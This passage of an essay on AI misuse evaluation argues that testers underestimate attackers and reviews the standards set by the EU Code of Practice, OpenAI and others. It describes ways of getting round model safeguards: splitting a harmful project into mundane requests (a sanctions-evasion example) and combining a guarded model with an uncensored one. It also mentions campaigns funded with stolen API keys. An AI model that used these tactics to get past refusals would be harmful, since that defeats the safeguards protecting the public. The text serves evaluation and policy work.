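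Attackers can also divide a task so that no single part looks harmful. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotations and compare prices, in order to get European equipment into Russia despite trade controls. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane. A benchmark of openly harmful requests, such as StrongREJECT, doesn't test for this, so a model that refused every question on it could still have helped the manager.

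An attacker can use different models for different parts of a project. Suppose a project has ten steps. A strong, guarded model can do all ten but refuses one, and a weak, uncensored model can do only three, including the refused one. Each model fails a test that requires the whole project, but someone using both can finish it. The dating-app studio similarly divided its work among models, though for different reasons. Claude held the conversations, a smaller model suggested replies for human workers, and a third model made the pictures.

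Finally, attackers may spend more than testers do. One group of hackers in China ran a program that searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and it found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. Few evaluations run for that long on one kind of target. Attackers can also use other people's money. The hacktivist who targeted political parties ran the whole campaign for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, who paid for the computation. A tester who estimated the budget from what a lone hacktivist could afford would set it too low.

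### Rules on matching attackers

Regulators and developers increasingly expect testers to try as hard as attackers would, but have said little about how much effort that requires. In Europe, the main text is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

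Developers who sign the code promise to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the "misuse actors" in each risk scenario could. The code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. Developers also promise to give the model tools like those it will have in use, and they must test how well their safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking. Their evaluators should get suitable access to the model, which can include access to its activations and to a helpful-only version if one exists.

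The code doesn't specify the resources of the attacker that testers have to match when they test for misuse. It gives figures only for protecting a model's weights from theft, where it describes outsiders roughly equal to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and existing hacking infrastructure. Developers don't have to assume the same resources in misuse testing, and evaluators can get much less time than these thieves. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most evaluations, while the bird flu researcher alone spent several weeks with Claude.

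OpenAI's standard for open models is that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Its test case of an attacker with a seven-figure budget is one interpretation of that standard. The UK's AI Security Institute also models different kinds of attacker through elicitation experiments, which try to bring out a model's full abilities.

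Tse and colleagues, of the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, distinguish four kinds of attacker: ordinary users with published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups whose money, data and expertise are comparable to a model developer's. They recommend judging an open model by what the well-resourced groups could extract from it, since everyone else may soon be able to download the result.

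Evidence from threat reports mostly supports this approach over matching a typical attacker. Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The measure of skill is rough, because Claude graded it from users' prompts and use of tools. But if tools spread quickly from experts to beginners, a tester who matches the average attacker's skill will soon test too weakly.

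Tse and colleagues go too far when they say tampering tests give tighter upper bounds on what attackers could extract from a model's weights. When attackers have the weights, the tester's result is only a lower bound on what they could extract. The paper's other recommendations allow for this by asking developers to set a lower threshold of dangerous ability for open models than for closed ones, report wider uncertainty, and consider releasing a model in stages. A developer who has given access only to selected users can still withdraw the model if someone finds a stronger attack.
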